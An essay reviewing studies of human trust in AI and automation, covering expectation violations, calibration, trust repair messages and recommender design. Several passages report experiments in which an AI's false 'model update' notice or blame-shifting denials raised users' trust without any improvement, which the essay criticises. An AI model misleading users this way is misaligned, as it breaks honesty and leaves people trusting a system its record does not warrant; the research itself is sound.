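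People bring expectations to a system even when nobody tells them how accurate it is. *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) repeated the team's glass-factory experiment with 30 people and seven quality monitors that were right between 30% and 90% of the time. Participants saw the true condition of every glass but were given no accuracy figures. Within five trials, they trusted the more accurate monitors more. Trust rose for monitors above 70% accuracy and fell for those below. The paper treats 70% as a threshold, but on the Beta model such a threshold depends on starting trust. It may therefore reflect what these students and IT professionals expected more than anything about the monitors, and stating a monitor's accuracy could shift it.

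### When nobody reveals the right answer

In the experiments by Dietvorst, by Li and Steyvers, and by Yu, participants saw the correct answer after each forecast or judgement, while Yin's participants saw a total. Without outcome feedback, people can notice an error only by comparing the advice with what they already know or can look up. On tasks they cannot check at all, they must rely on other cues.

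Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied people who could look up information. Their 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a clerical job in insurance and finance, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and then an algorithm's rating. For three applicants, the algorithm's rating was accurate, judged against psychology graduate students' ratings in a pilot study. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Nobody told the participants which ratings were wrong.

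Participants still noticed the inaccurate ratings, at least in part. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 15 points when it was accurate and 27 when it was not. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.97 for accurate ratings and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. After each applicant, participants also said whether the algorithm had returned the value they expected. Inaccurate ratings raised this measure of violated expectations by 0.62 points, and each additional point was associated with a 0.72-point drop in trust. The product of these two figures, 0.45, accounts for the whole difference in trust.

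So errors seem to have lowered trust only to the extent that people found them surprising. The evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. Participants rated surprise and trust together, after seeing the output, so distrust could have affected their surprise ratings. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by making violated expectations central to their analysis while writing the paper, and they did not measure beforehand what people expected of the algorithm.

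In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust (2019)*, people relied most on a classifier that was right 97% of the time and least on one that was right 3% of the time. The quality of the explanations mattered less. The paper suggests this is because an accurate classifier contradicts people's expectations less often.

In Hunsicker's study, violated expectations explained less of participants' behavior than of what they said. These expectations accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which people moved further away from inaccurate ratings. The researchers suspect the reason is anchoring, the tendency to be drawn toward a number one has just seen, even if one doubts it.

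Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, language skills and other features had affected the algorithm's rating. When the rating was inaccurate, the chart was wrong too, and participants could have seen this by checking the CV. People with charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people without them, although Hunsicker and colleagues had hoped the charts would expose the errors. People with charts also reported understanding the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). A recommender that gives a plausible explanation for a badly chosen exercise may likewise persuade a pupil to do it.

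### What people read first and what they see later

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried to separate the expectations people form before using an AI from what they learn while using it. They asked 418 people in the UK, most without specialist knowledge, to judge an AI's predictions on 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants never saw the true diagnosis.

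Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, and three saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of cases, each with a different mix of AI errors.

The examples had little effect, and it made no difference whether they showed the AI at its most or least confident. Only the group that learned about the system's limits differed reliably from the group without examples, and only when people rated individual predictions. The average score on a general trust questionnaire was 3.93 out of 5 before the 15 cases and 3.89 afterwards. People's ratings also did not match the AI's accuracy any better as they saw more cases.

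Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introduction they read. But their main figures partly reflect how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, usually on that person's own set of cases. If everyone rated their trust at 0.70, the distance would be 0.05 for a set on which the AI was right 75% of the time and 0.15 for a set on which it was right 55% of the time, even if nobody noticed any difference. For ratings of individual predictions, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction about 3%. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were about 6% and 5%. The cases and the introduction therefore had similar, small effects on trust, which is unsurprising if people could not tell a correct prediction from a wrong one.

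### Errors that leave no trace in trust

People can also miss errors in conversation with a chatbot. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that tracks a user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness and reacts when the two diverge. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, a researcher sometimes altered the prompts to introduce flaws. The trust score was based mostly on whether the participant accepted each response, and partly on ratings.

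The other score started at 0.925 for everyone, the underlying language model's result on a broad test of general knowledge, and changed when an observer judged that something good or bad had happened. It therefore did not measure how well the chatbot performed. Participants' trust scores started at 0.66 on average, so all 15 sessions began with the label "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered a question.

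In the logs, the observer lowered the chatbot's score 25 times, and on 16 of those occasions the participant's trust score did not change. This happened with participants both with and without a background in the field. They may have missed the flaw or thought it too small to matter. The trust score also depends mostly on whether participants accepted a response, so it would stay the same if someone accepted one despite private doubts. Trust fell after three of nine corrections. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can reveal a flaw the user had overlooked, which complicates the use of messages meant to repair trust.

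Participants' comments fit the idea that errors reduce trust more where people expect precision. They tolerated incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but not mistakes in calculations, classifications or sources. One participant in the legal scenario said that for professional work, "misuse of precise terms destroys trust". Each scenario had five participants, so these remarks illustrate the idea but do not establish it for users in general.

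Recommenders often ask people for feedback, for example by letting them mark a suggestion as unsuitable. Honeycutt and Nourani (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that giving feedback can lower trust. When a task had an objectively correct answer, people who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. The researchers found no such effect when the feedback concerned a matter of opinion. A film recommender should therefore lose little trust by asking for ratings. An exercise recommender may lose more, because a pupil who presses "too hard" could mean that she disliked the exercise or that the program misjudged her level.

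## Trust repair experiments: apologies, denials, promises and model updates

In the plant simulations, operators regained some of their trust once the machine worked properly again, without any message about the fault. That can take a long time, and a user who no longer looks at a program's advice may never notice that it has improved. Researchers have therefore tested whether an apology, a denial or notice of an update can restore trust sooner. A message can also raise trust in a machine that has not improved, so the experiments should be judged by more than whether trust went up.

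### From job candidates to machines

The idea of trust repair comes from organisational psychology. *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) starts from a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks. Participants watched videos of job candidates whose references had accused them of filing an incorrect tax return. The accusation suggested that the candidate lacked either competence or integrity, and the candidate then apologised or denied it. Apologies restored trust better than denials when the accusation concerned competence, while denials worked better when it concerned integrity.

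Admitting a mistake may do little damage to trust because competent people make mistakes too, and regret suggests that the person will take more care. Confessing to cheating may do more damage because honest people rarely cheat even once, so a confession convinces others that the person is dishonest, while a denial leaves some doubt.

Researchers who study machines borrowed both replies and tested others. The table follows the definitions in Esterwood and Robert's *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction) and in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), who added the model update. The examples are invented.

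| Message | Example from an exercise program | Why it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, that exercise was too hard for you." | It expresses regret and admits fault, which may improve how the user sees the program |
| Denial | "I chose correctly. Something else must have gone wrong." | It moves the blame elsewhere |
| Explanation | "Your answers from last week didn't load, so I used older ones." | It gives the cause, so the user can judge whether the error will recur |
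| Promise | "I'll choose better next time." | It leads the user to expect better performance |
| Model update | "We have updated the software that chooses your exercises." | It suggests that the cause of the errors has gone |

Promises and model updates both concern future performance, but a promise may never be kept, whereas a notice that the model has been updated is already true or false when it is issued.

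The right message also depends on what went wrong. Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, distinguish four kinds of failure in robots. In a system failure, the robot does not work as designed. In a design failure, it works as designed, but the design is flawed. In an expectation failure, the robot behaves as it should, but not as the user expected. The fourth kind is a mistake by the user. For a system failure, they suggest a fix, an explanation, an apology or an alternative. For an expectation failure, they suggest explanations, apologies, clearer interaction and training, but no fix, because the robot is already behaving as it should.

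Suppose a program gives a pupil a hard exercise because her teacher wants her to practise hard ones. This is an expectation failure, and the program should not promise to choose better next time, because the next exercise should be just as hard. The taxonomy is based on its authors' discussions and reading of the literature, so its pairings of failures and remedies are proposals to be tested in experiments.

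### A taxi dispatcher that apologised or denied

Quinn tested whether the 2004 result holds for automation. Students played a driver for a ride-hailing company and had up to ten seconds to choose each customer, while also watching a text panel for a call sign. A program called TED ranked the customers by distance. TED failed on 40 of the 200 choices in each of two blocks, and the driver lost the fare each time.

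In one block, TED's messages attributed the failures to incompetence, such as overlooking a traffic jam. In the other, the messages showed that TED had favoured the company over the driver, for example by giving the fare to a driver with a better rating. Half the students always saw apologies and half always saw denials. After each block, the students rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 100.

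| Message after each failure | Trust after the block of competence failures | Trust after the block of integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Trust was significantly higher when TED apologised for incompetence than when it apologised for favouring the company. Trust was higher when TED denied favouring the company than when it denied incompetence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Quinn concludes that apologies repair trust after failures of competence and damage it after failures of integrity.

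The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every group received messages, and nobody rated their trust before the failures began, so the experiment can't show whether any message repaired trust. Only the first 20 participants rated TED's integrity, and their ratings were almost the same after both blocks (4.33 and 4.28 out of 7), so the two kinds of failure may have looked much alike to participants. Each student also saw about 80 messages, and Quinn suspects that apologies lose their effect when failures are frequent.

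After an integrity failure, TED blamed the company in its denial, claiming that the company had forced it to send another driver. The students then rated "the automation", so their ratings would not have captured any distrust of the company. A shop's recommender could similarly protect its own ratings by blaming the shop's policy for a sponsored suggestion, while customers lost trust in the shop.

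### Human-like agents

A trust repair message might work better if its sender seems more human. Quinn summarises a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues in which people could accept or ignore advice from a machine, an animated character or a human. The more human-like the adviser was, the more people followed its advice and the better their trust withstood its failures, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. Apologies raised trust in all three advisers.

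Resilient trust is useful if errors would otherwise make people trust an adviser too little, but it only delays the correction if they already trusted it too much. A 2012 experiment by de Visser's team found that people's trust in human-like agents matched the agents' performance more closely than their trust in machine-like ones did. This is better evidence that a human appearance might help, because it concerns how well trust matches performance as well as how much people trust.

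The most effective apology may also depend on how an agent looks. According to Pareek and colleagues, Kim and Song found that apologies worked better when a human-like agent blamed itself and a machine-like agent blamed an outside cause.

### Mixed results with robots

By 2022 there were enough trust repair experiments on robots for a review, but too few for clear answers. Esterwood and Robert found 22 studies, 12 of which tested apologies, the most common message. Where a study had a clear result for a message, they counted it as follows.

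| Message | Restored trust | Did not restore trust | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 studies | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A count like this is crude because the table gives small experiments, which can easily miss a real effect, the same weight as large ones. For example, a study of 39 people found that the timing of an explanation mattered, while a study of 18 found that it did not.

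Esterwood and Robert suggest why results might differ. In one study, explanations worked less well when the robot's failure was more serious. Denials can work only if there is some doubt about what happened, and most experiments leave none. Denials worked in the study that described a self-driving car's failure in audio and failed in the one that showed it on video. A pupil who has just wasted an evening on an impossible exercise has seen the failure first-hand, much like the people who watched the video.

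None of the 22 studies looked at violations of benevolence, in which a robot appears to work against its user. This is a serious gap for recommenders, because a program that steers pupils towards paid courses violates benevolence more than competence. Experiments on robots that drop boxes or take wrong turnings offer little guidance on how to repair the damage.

### Three errors in ten boxes

Most experiments include one failure and one message, whereas a recommender will fail repeatedly. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, therefore had a robot fail three times. One hundred people, recruited online, checked the serial numbers on ten boxes that the robot brought them in a virtual warehouse. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each error, the robot apologised, denied the error, explained it, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. Participants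 rated their trust just before and after each error.

People whose robot erred and stayed silent lost about one point more on the trust scale after each error than people whose robot made no mistakes. The type of message had no statistically significant overall effect after any of the three errors, although the effect was close to significant after the first.

The researchers expected that people who liked the idea of working with robots would respond better to promises and explanations, because these let them keep their good opinion. After the second error, promises worked better the more positive a person's attitude was, and may have been the least effective message for people with less positive attitudes. After the first and third errors, attitude did not significantly affect how well the messages worked.

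Esterwood and Robert suggest that people were still forming their trust at the first error and revising it at the third, so their trust was settled only at the second. Chance is a simpler explanation. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference between promises and silence at the second error was barely significant. Esterwood and Robert also counted any rise in trust after an error as zero, so a message that raised trust above its earlier level would have looked no better than one that only prevented a fall.

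In another experiment with repeated violations, Esterwood and Robert found that no message restored trust to its level before the robot's errors. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) report this result in *When Robots Say No* and point out that the robot kept making errors, which may not have left enough time for trust to recover. If so, an apology followed by another error a few minutes later is unlikely to help, whatever its wording.

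### Repair as persuasion

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, try to explain the conflicting results by treating repair messages as persuasion. They reason that trust is an attitude and a repair message tries to change it, so they apply the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo published in 1986.

In this theory, people can be persuaded along two routes. On the central route, a person thinks through a message that contains real information, such as an explanation of what caused an error. On the peripheral route, she responds to a simple cue, such as the regret in an apology, without much thought. Which route she takes depends on the message and the person. A detailed explanation does little for someone too busy to read it, while a driver who gets a bare apology after her car swerves may still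 work out that it was avoiding a pothole.

Trust gained through the central route should last and withstand later errors, while trust gained through the peripheral route should fade quickly. Repeating an informative message should make it more effective, because people get another chance to understand it, but repeating a bare apology should make it less effective. A heavy workload should reduce the effect of explanations more than that of apologies.

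In a 2015 experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, a simulated robot guided people badly and then offered to lead them out of a building in an emergency. Pak and Rovira report that apologies and promises failed when they came straight after the first mistake and worked when they came just before the next decision. They suggest that the early messages also worked, but that the effect had faded by the time the researchers measured it. If so, the timing of the measurement matters a great deal. Quinn, and Tolmeijer and colleagues, also report that the later messages worked better, but Esterwood and Robert cite the same study as evidence that prompt messages work better.

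For an exercise recommender, this would favour showing an apology when the pupil next opens the program rather than when she closes it in annoyance. But if Pak and Rovira are right that the effect of an apology fades, it would help her only through that day's decision.

The theory accounts for some other results. In a 2023 study by Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, people watched videos in which a robot did something unexpected. A detailed explanation restored trust, but a bare acknowledgement or a statement that the action suited the mission's goals did not. In a 2018 study by Kohn and colleagues of faults in self-driving cars, only one of ten messages, a plain apology, repaired trust, and adding a cause seemed to weaken it. Pak and Rovira suggest that the added cause distracted people from the regret but was too thin to persuade them by itself.

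The theory is neat, but it can easily accommodate any outcome. If an explanation fails, it may have lacked detail. If an apology fails, its effect may have faded, and if it succeeds, researchers may have measured trust soon enough. Pak and Rovira, who call the model preliminary, judged for themselves how much information each message contained, and most of the studies did not measure workload or ability. The model's predictions can still be tested. Researchers could show one group an apology and another an explanation, then measure trust immediately and again a week later. If the model is right, any advantage of the apology should be gone by the second measurement.

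### Explaining a refusal

In an experiment from October 2025, Webb and colleagues followed trust over time after an explanation. They had 38 people play a firefighting game alongside a robot, which players needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when a player called it. One group saw the message "I'm busy." The other read that the robot first had to help someone out of the building, which was true, though players could not see it. In both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was identical.

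| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely softened the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, while the other group regained about half of what it had lost. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and only later consider the reason. This fits Pak and Rovira's central route, in which people process a message with effort and its effects last.

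A longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the first group and 5.79 in the second. The researchers take it as a sign that the explanation helped that only the first fall was statistically significant, but two falls of nearly the same size are poor evidence of a difference, and each group had only 19 people. "I'm busy" is also a curt reply that might have slowed recovery by itself, so the experiment compares a good message with a poor one and doesn't show how trust would have recovered with no message.

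The robot had also done nothing wrong. In the taxonomy by Tolmeijer and colleagues, this was an expectation failure. The explanation gave players a fact that showed the robot still shared their goal. The closest parallel in a learning program is a hard exercise that a teacher has asked for. A line such as "your teacher would like you to practise these" could serve the same purpose as the explanation.

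### Same accuracy, different trust

The strongest evidence that a message alone can change trust comes from experiments by Pareek and colleagues. They also studied how people judge advice on matters they do not understand, which pupils have to do every day.

The researchers recruited 300 people online, 150 for each of two tasks. In one task, participants saw pictures of shapes and a simulated AI's label for each. Half the shapes were circles, rectangles and triangles. The researchers had invented the other half, with names such as "Scleratice" and "Pyrangle", so nobody could know them. The other task used animals in the same way, mixing familiar ones such as cats and horses with obscure ones such as the markhor (a wild goat) and the perentie (a lizard). For each picture, participants said whether they thought the AI's label was right and how confident they were. They never learned the correct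 answers.

The division between familiar and unfamiliar items worked. Participants judged the labels of familiar shapes correctly 99.7% of the time and those of invented shapes 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. For animals, the figures were 90.4% and 49.2%.

Each session had three phases of ten pictures. The AI was right on 80% of pictures in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Between the second and third phases, four of the five groups in each task saw an apology, a denial, a promise or notice of a model update, and the fifth saw no message. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a twelve-item questionnaire after each phase.

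#### Judging the unfamiliar by the familiar

People used the AI's success on familiar items to decide whether to believe it about unfamiliar ones, and many participants described doing this. The odds that they accepted its next label for an unfamiliar item were 1.62 times as high after a correct label for a familiar item as after an error in the shapes task, and 1.56 times as high in the animals task. If someone accepted half the unfamiliar labels after an error, the shapes result would mean accepting about 62% after a success.

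The figures do not quite show that people were reacting to the previous item. The AI made far more errors in the second phase than in the other two, and trust was falling then anyway. A general loss of trust during that phase could produce much of the same pattern.

Either way, the habit makes sense only if the AI is about equally good at both kinds of task. Pareek and colleagues warn that it will otherwise produce undeserved trust or distrust. A pupil might see that a recommender chooses well in arithmetic, which she knows, and then trust it in algebra, where it has few of her answers to work from. She might also distrust the good exercises it sets in a topic she is learning because it set her silly ones in a topic she mastered long ago.

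#### What the messages did

The bad phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly in the group that received no message. The table compares the other groups' final trust with that group's. The comparisons are calculated from the reported differences between pairs of messages, which adjust for each person's earlier trust in the AI.

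| Message before the third phase | Shapes: trust compared with no message | Animals: trust compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The messages ranked in nearly the same order in two quite different tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Notice of a model update restored trust to above its level in the first phase, and it did significantly better than no message, the promise and the denial. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but neither differed significantly from no message. The evidence that updates raise trust is therefore good, but the evidence that apologies help, or that denials are worse than saying nothing, is weaker than Pareek and colleagues suggest.

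Participants' comments help explain the order. Some accepted the apology because the AI seemed to regret its errors, but others pointed out that software has no feelings. Several found the promise insincere or assumed the AI had already been doing its best. The denial struck people as dishonest, since they had just watched the AI get common animals wrong. The update gave them a reason to expect better results, and one participant wrote that it removed the suspicion that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose.

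That last comment connects with the theories of trust. The update notice contains nothing about motives, but it seems to have resolved a doubt about them by implying an innocent cause, a faulty model. Pareek and colleagues think this implied cause is a main reason the notice worked.

Each message began by acknowledging that the participant's trust had fallen and ended with a hope of regaining it, and the group without a message saw neither. A six-second pause followed the update notice to make it more believable. These details could explain some of the differences, but are unlikely to explain the gap between updates and denials. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the update's effect would last until the next day.

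The AI was a script that had not been updated, and its accuracy in the third phase was 80% for all participants. Pareek and colleagues take the result to show that trust depends on how a system responds to its errors as well as on its accuracy. The result also shows that a false statement about a system can raise people's trust in it more than a true record of improvement does.

### When an AI corrects somebody else

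An AI can also correct a person's error. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, February 2026) tested who gets the credit. In the study, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the cases, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Everyone still ended up with a correct schedule, because the error was always caught by the adviser using a rule book, an AI that the adviser chose to consult, or an AI that monitored the conversation automatically.

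Participants then rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| How the advising worked | Adviser made no error | Adviser made an error |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone, with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser could consult an AI | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Errors lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, although no student was worse off. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the error. The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, but the table seems to show a smaller loss of trust in the adviser under automatic monitoring. With about 26 people in each cell, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of monitoring.

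Kim and colleagues interpret the result to mean that responsibility stays with the human people deal with. Another, simpler reading is that the adviser's error was real evidence about the adviser, and people were right to count it even though the outcome was good. On this reading, participants had little reason to change their opinion of the AI, since it made only one correct catch, which they couldn't check. The AI was also never wrong in this experiment, and people might respond differently to one that sometimes raises false alarms.

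The finding matters where a recommender works alongside a teacher. If the program flags a teacher's exercise as unsuitable in front of the class, pupils may trust the teacher less without trusting the program more. Showing the correction only to the teacher would avoid that, but it would also hide information that could help pupils judge how much to trust her choices.

### Should a message raise trust when accuracy has not changed?

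Most repair experiments count a message as a success if it raises trust. If the goal is calibrated trust, higher trust is an improvement only when trust was too low. A message that persuades people to trust a machine more than its record warrants makes them worse at using it.

Critics first point to the update notice. Participants who saw it trusted the AI more at the end than after the first phase, even though it was equally accurate in both phases and had been wrong on eight of the ten pictures in between. It was right on 18 of 30 pictures overall, which does not seem to justify more trust than its record on the first ten alone.

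Critics can add that the message most effective at restoring trust may not be the most honest one. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that had strayed from its instructions regained the most trust by blaming outside causes and the least by admitting a failure of integrity. Quinn suggests that denials may be the safer choice when users cannot verify the cause of a failure. This may be sound advice for keeping trust high, but users most need the truth when they cannot check it themselves. A company that chose its messages by testing which ones kept customers would have a strong incentive to shift towards blaming outside causes.

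Dishonest messages may also fail in the long run. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research that found trust recovered after a series of trustworthy actions, but never fully if deception had accompanied the original offence. Deception also weakened the effect of later promises. A pupil who learns that the "update" changed nothing will have reason to doubt later notices, even true ones.

Defenders of repair messages can reply that trust after an error is often too low. Errors usually lower trust more than successes raise it, so recovery can be slow. On this view, the group in Pareek's study that saw no message trusted the AI too little, because its trust stayed low after the AI's accuracy had returned to 80%. A critic would answer that a system whose accuracy has collapsed once without explanation may fail that way again, so some lasting caution is reasonable. The questionnaire ratings can't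 show which side is right, since nobody knows which rating from 1 to 7 suits an AI that is right 80% of the time.

A better defence of trust repair messages is that they can carry information missing from the record of successes and errors. The firefighting robot's explanation told players why it had not come. A true update notice tells users that earlier errors came from software no longer in use, so they can reasonably give those errors less weight. A running count of good and bad experiences, as in the Beta model, cannot make this adjustment. An update may raise expected accuracy without changing the past record, and in such cases trust ought to rise before the user sees a new success.

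How far it should rise depends on how believable the message is. Suppose the pupil's recommender has dropped from 80% to 20% accuracy, and she chooses correctly 60% of the time by herself. A notice then tells her that the company has fixed the fault. If it has, following the program again gains her 20 points. If it hasn't, she loses 40. She should follow it only if she thinks the notice has more than a two-thirds chance of being true:

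0.80 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p) > 0.60, which gives p > 2/3

She can do better by checking. If the program is back at 80%, the chance that its next three recommendations are all good is 51%. If it is still at 20%, the chance is under 1%. Three good choices in a topic she knows well would be strong evidence that the fix is real, at least for that topic. Without the notice, she might never have checked. A message that persuades her to try three exercises can improve her calibration even if she half disbelieves it, but if it persuades her to follow the program without question, her evening's work depends on the writer being right.

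This suggests that designers should aim for accurate trust. Experiments usually measure whether trust returned to its level before the error, but that level may have been wrong. If an advertisement led the pupil to expect the program to be right 95% of the time, and its errors lowered her expectation to the true 80%, her trust needs no repair. Pak and Rovira agree that the aim is accurate calibration and not the highest possible trust, although a theory of persuasion applies equally well to true and false messages. They also mention a 2020 framework by de Visser and colleagues in which repair is one of four tools, alongside explanation, transparency and "trust dampening". A notice at the start of a new topic that the program still has little information about the pupil would count as dampening.

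Researchers could test messages by this standard with a small change to Pareek's design. Half the participants would use an AI that improves in the third phase, and half would use one that stays bad. Within each half, some would see an update notice and some would not. A good message would lead people to accept more correct labels from the improved AI without accepting more wrong ones from the bad AI. A message that raised acceptance equally in both groups would have increased trust without helping people judge whether the AI deserved it.

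## Experiments with recommenders of music, films and products

Researchers who study recommenders of music, films and products use people's own taste as the standard of accuracy, because a song recommendation is wrong only if the listener dislikes the song, and only the listener can say whether she does. This creates a difficulty, because a recommendation can change the taste it is meant to predict. The simulated plants did not have this problem, since a heater that burns the milk is faulty whatever the operator thinks of it.

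### How a recommender predicts taste

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which means recommending items that people with similar tastes have liked. In its simplest form, the program compares a user's past ratings with everyone else's and gives each other person a weight for how closely the two agree. It then averages those people's ratings of a film the user hasn't seen. Say Ben's ratings agree closely with Ana's (a weight of 0.9) and Carla's agree only slightly (0.3). Ben gave the film five stars and Carla gave it two, so for Ana:

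predicted rating = (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 4.25

The program does the same for other films and recommends those with the highest predictions. It needs no information about the films themselves, unlike content-based filtering, which looks for films with features like those of films the user has enjoyed. Demographic filtering uses characteristics such as the user's age.

Collaborative filtering works poorly when people have rated few items in common. *Trust-Related Effects of Expertise and Similarity Cues in Human-Generated Recommendations* (Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) describes a film experiment that used a public collection of 20 million ratings, given by 138,493 people to 27,278 films. These ratings cover only about 0.5% of the possible pairs of person and film. The experiment's program used matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each person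 and each film. It chooses these numbers so that combining a person's list with a film's list reproduces the known ratings, and then combines the lists to predict the missing ones.

Developers can measure accuracy by hiding some of a user's ratings and checking how closely the program predicts them, or by counting how many recommended items the user goes on to like. In both cases, what counts as an error depends on the user's opinion.

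Berkovsky, Taib and Conway (2017) point out in *How to Recommend?* that recommenders also differ from other automation in what users risk and know. A bad film wastes an evening at most, so users are not very vulnerable. They also tend to know the field and have already seen some of the films on the list, so they notice poor suggestions more easily than a layperson notices a wrong diagnosis.

### Two meanings of trust

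In research on recommenders, "trust" sometimes refers to a number that the program calculates about its users. O'Donovan and Smyth proposed such a number in 2005. They argued that similar taste is not enough to make someone a good source of ratings, since a friend who usually agrees with you may know little about a particular item. Their method therefore also considers how much each person's ratings have contributed to good recommendations in the past. If predictions based on a person's ratings have often been wrong, those ratings count for less. This kind of trust is closer to what automation researchers call reliability than to an attitude.

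Massa and Avesani, in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, used links of trust between members of Epinions, a product review site. Their algorithm passes trust along these links, so if Ana trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, it gives Ana some trust in Carla too. It then uses this trust in place of similarity between people's ratings, which helps when two people have rated few of the same things. This method gave the most accurate predictions in their test and still covered a good share of items. *Is Trust Robust?* compared five trust-based methods under attacks meant to shift an item's predicted rating. The methods could make the shift smaller or larger, depending on how the program built its model of trust.

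Trust in Lee and See's sense is the user's attitude to the recommender itself, and only this kind of trust can fall after a bad suggestion. It can still affect the data the recommender learns from. Recommenders usually assume that people click on what interests them. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* argues that this assumption fails when users behave strategically, and that their trust in the platform is a key influence on whether they do. For example, someone may avoid a silly video she would enjoy because she expects to be shown many more like it, which gives the recommender misleading data.

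### Winning trust with the look of a list

Much of the early research was about how a page's design could make people trust its recommendations. Pu and Chen (2006), in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces*, compared two ways of presenting 25 products. One was a ranked list with a "why" note comparing each product with the most popular one. The other put the most popular product at the top and sorted the rest into four groups, each under a heading stating a trade-off, such as a lower price and faster processor but more weight. Seventy-two volunteers used both, choosing a laptop with one and a camera with the other, and rated each interface from 1 to 5.

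| Average rating | Grouped list | List with "why" notes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 3.31 | 2.75 |
| Intention to use it again | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| Perceived effort | 2.54 | 3.10 |

People preferred the grouped list on all three measures, although they took about 2.6 minutes with either list. None of the questions mentioned trust. Pu and Chen inferred it from statements such as "I felt comfortable using the interface", which people could agree with just because the page was tidy. The products were also equally good in both lists, and only about one person in ten chose the top one, so we can learn little from the experiment about trust in the recommendations.

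In an earlier survey of 53 people, Pu and Chen found that those who thought a recommender competent were more inclined to return to it. They were not necessarily more inclined to buy from the same site, because they wanted to compare prices elsewhere first. People can therefore trust a recommender's knowledge of laptops without trusting the shop that runs it.

Berkovsky and colleagues compared nine features of film recommenders, three at a time. Their 102 participants, recruited online, looked at three lists side by side and picked the one they found most trustworthy, as well as the ones that seemed most knowledgeable, most honest and so on. In one comparison, the three lists contained the same films and differed only in presentation. Later, the participants chose again after reading a sentence about how each recommender worked. For the list with star ratings, participants read that the recommender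 favoured films popular on IMDb, a large film database.

| Presentation of the films | Most trustworthy, before the sentence | Most trustworthy, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by genre | 52% | 35% |
| Star ratings | 30% | 51% |
| Picture of a person who recommends them | 18% | 14% |

Participants said the stars reflected many people's votes. The films had not changed, so information about process, in Lee and See's sense, changed their choices. When the lists contained different films, the same kind of sentence had an even larger effect on one question. The share who thought the most varied list came from the most knowledgeable recommender rose from 18% to 43%, apparently because people had not noticed the variety before.

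These percentages measure which list people preferred, not how much they trusted it, because someone who distrusted all three still had to pick one. Participants also didn't watch any of the films, so their answers concern what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust.

### Saying who or what made the choice

A description of how a recommender works can affect people's opinions of it, even if the description is false. In an experiment with 226 people, *User trust in recommendation systems* varied both the quality of a film recommender's suggestions and the method it claimed to use. Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences reports that people rated the recommendations higher when they believed the program used collaborative rather than content-based filtering, although the claimed method did not affect which films they were shown. People trusted content-based filtering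 more than demographic filtering because they felt that its suggestions reflected their personal identity.

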